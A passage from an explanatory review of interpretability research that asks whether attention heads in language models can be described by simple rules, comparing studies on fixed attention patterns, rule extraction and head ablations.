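Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did something similar in language models. Their replacement weights ignore the words entirely:

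P_ij = exp(a_j + r_(i−j)) / Σ_k exp(a_k + r_(i−k))

The number a_j measures the head's tendency to attend to position j, such as the first token, and r_(i−j) measures its tendency to attend to tokens at distance i−j. The head still mixes the current text's value vectors, but in the same proportions for every text. The researchers chose the heads whose attention varied least from text to text.

In a model with 124 million parameters, fixing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised the final perplexity by 0.77%. Fixing them after training, when the model could no longer adapt, raised it by 8.2%. The 8.2% increase is smaller than the 16% increase with programs, but the two studies used different texts and chose heads differently. Rules for many of the easiest heads may not need to refer to words.

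Li and colleagues also compared fixing heads with pruning them. With half of the heads affected and the same amount of training text, perplexity rose by 2.5% when they fixed the low-variance heads, 3.0% when they pruned them, and 3.6% when they fixed randomly chosen heads. The low-variance heads therefore contributed somewhat to the model's predictions. In other comparisons, pruning did better than fixing when they chose heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each head's output. They conclude that low variance identifies heads whose weights can be fixed, but does not generally show which heads to remove.

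A memory test gave clearer evidence that simple heads can be useful. The researchers trained the models to look up values in texts with eight key–value pairs each, then tested them on texts of the same length with 64 pairs. The model with fixed heads answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 26–29% for the ordinary model and the pruned ones.

### Heads reading novels

Mistral-7B's heads look much less simple on ordinary prose. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran the model on 2,048-token passages from four novels and sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads into twelve operations. These included attending to the previous token, to the start of a sentence, and to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, which Oskin defined broadly and excluded. In the median head, the most common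 operation accounted for only 23% of the remaining attention.

These results are compatible with the high overlaps in Hayes and colleagues' study. If a head puts 60% of its attention on sinks and 23% of the remaining 40% on one operation, a rule covering both would describe 69% of its attention, mostly because of the sinks. A program can also combine several operations, and simple stories probably require fewer operations than novels do.

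The number of simple heads also depends on how broad a rule can be. When Oskin kept the twelve operations separate, only one of the 1,024 heads was nearly pure. When he merged the operations into four families, 191 heads attended almost exclusively to nearby tokens. This broader rule describes those heads accurately but doesn't specify which nearby tokens they attend to.

Oskin then looked at 16 heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token. A simple forecaster predicted the model's next token from the words alone. Copying the word that followed the occurrence the heads found raised the forecaster's accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the occurrence by a rule instead, such as the longest match with the preceding words, raised it by at most 0.96 points.

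When the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong, the occurrence they picked out usually had no preceding word in common with the current text. For example, after "to pay the", they picked out "to tell the coach" from earlier in the same scene. They seem to respond to the scene or subject as well as to matching words. Oskin did not ablate these heads, so the model may not depend on them for these predictions.

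Attention can also be regular without following a rule that people can read. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) took attention maps from models that write code, hid half of each map, and trained an image-processing network to fill in the missing half. The network reproduced the main patterns, and its error rose only modestly on maps from models it had not trained on. The maps are therefore predictable, but the network has about 126 million parameters, so it doesn't provide a short description of any head.

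### Rules for what a head writes

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to predict both a head's attention and part of its result. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the context vectors of each head in GPT-2 small, then looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. They describe three types of rule.

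| Rule | Example from GPT-2's first layer |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A feature is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier |
| Absence | A feature is active at "com" after "://", but weaker if "twitter" also appeared |
| Counting | A feature tends to be stronger when "games" has appeared several times |

To find skip-gram rules, the researchers multiplied features of the residual stream by the head's matrices. They looked for pairs in which one feature attracts attention from the other and also promotes the output feature. They tested the rules on 100 features per head, using the texts where each feature was strongest and random texts where it was inactive. About 100 skip-grams described a majority of features well. Some of the lists of skip-grams are easy to summarise, such as one that pairs "vehicle" and "truck" with words like "cruise" and "seat". The rules worked better in early layers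 than in later layers.

The test is lenient, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. Random texts rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so they seldom reveal that a rule is too broad. A web address containing "twitter" would show that the skip-gram for "://" and "com" is too broad, but few random texts contain such an address.

Absence rules arise mainly from competition for attention. In this example, full attention to "://" would push the feature up by 0.119, and full attention to "twitter" would push it down by only 0.007. If "twitter" takes half of the attention, the total falls from 0.119 to 0.056, almost entirely because "://" has lost that half. The researchers confirmed the effect by adding distracting tokens to the start of texts, which weakened the features. Even in the first layer, they found possible distractors for more than a quarter of features by one of the paper's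 figures and more than a third by another. A person who reads only the texts on which a feature is strong can easily miss these rules.

The method assumes that the feature that attracts a head's attention also supplies the content of its output. This excludes some well-understood heads, such as induction heads, which attend to a token because of what precedes it but copy the token itself. The researchers also did not put their rules back into the model, so the results do not show whether the model's predictions would stay the same if they did.

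Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, ignored attention patterns and used only the value and output matrices. They checked Elhage and colleagues' table of how strongly each attended token promotes every next token against lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals. In most of the models, a head counted as implementing the country-capital relation if, for at least 15% of the countries, the capital was among the ten tokens the country promoted most.

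The researchers tested these labels by disabling the labelled heads. The table shows accuracy in Pythia 12B, with unrelated tasks in the last two columns.

| Relation | All heads intact | Labelled heads disabled | Random heads disabled | Other tasks, all heads intact | Other tasks, labelled heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
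| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

For capitals, this is strong evidence that the labels identify heads the model needs for that task. For comparatives, disabling the heads also damaged other tasks, so those heads must do more than their labels describe. Many heads had several labels. Among heads with any label, 38% in GPT-2 XL had labels from more than one broad category, such as translation and grammar, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. The method also assigned additional functions to every head that earlier studies had named, which fits the evidence that many heads are polysemantic.

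Elhelo and Geva also looked for functions not on their list. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they found the 30 tokens that its matrices amplified most and the five tokens that each of these promoted most. GPT-4o reported a pattern in 62% of the heads, such as mapping "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases checked in a human study, it was right about whether a pattern was present. But 30 tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a clear pattern among them does not mean the head has only one function.

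The three studies also disagree about which layers are easiest to describe.

| Study | What the rule predicts | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Where the head attends | Later layers of GPT-2 small |
| Friedman and colleagues | Whether a feature is active in the context vector | Early layers of GPT-2 small |
| Elhelo and Geva | Which tokens the head promotes | Middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B |

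This probably reflects the methods as much as the heads. Friedman and colleagues can link features directly to words only in the first layer. Elhelo and Geva can describe only effects on next-token scores, but early heads often write information for later layers to use. So a head that one method cannot describe may still follow a simple rule that the method cannot express.

### What a convincing test would need

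A convincing test would use ordinary text, choose heads that matter, and replace both where each head looks and what it writes. To check that a head matters, researchers could compare the model's loss with the head intact, with its output replaced by an average, and with its output replaced by the rule's:

share recovered = (loss with average − loss with rule) / (loss with average − loss with head)

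If the loss is 3.00 with the original head, 3.02 when the rule replaces it, and 3.10 when its average output replaces it, the rule recovers 0.08 / 0.10 = 80% of the head's contribution. If using the average raises the loss only from 3.000 to 3.001, the head barely matters on that text, and the comparison is weak evidence about the rule. Testing heads in groups would help detect those with backups, meaning other heads that compensate when one is replaced.

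*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* replaces heads' whole outputs with ones computed by a rule that ignores word order. The rule uses the average attention between each pair of tokens in the vocabulary and the average value vector of each token. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs at the 1,000 most common tokens barely worsened the models' predictions during roughly the first hundred training steps.

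The same kind of rule fails in fully trained models. Replacing every head's output raised the loss on ordinary web text by an average of 2.36 in both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, which multiplies perplexity by more than ten. On sequences that required induction, the loss in GPT-2 rose by 9.19. Induction can be explained in one sentence, but this kind of rule cannot use word order, so whether a head counts as simple depends on what information a rule can use.

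Whole models can have short descriptions if their tasks are simple enough. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translated small transformers trained on formal problems into programs that were often short and readable. These programs describe the whole computation, including what the heads write. However, the models had far less to learn than a model of ordinary language does.

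Among studies of language models, McDougall and colleagues' work on copy suppression in GPT-2 small comes closest to the test described here, because they tested a rule for both where a head reads and what it writes on ordinary web text. The rule is short, but it depends on which tokens the model is already predicting when the head acts, so a program given only the text would have to reproduce those predictions before applying the rule.
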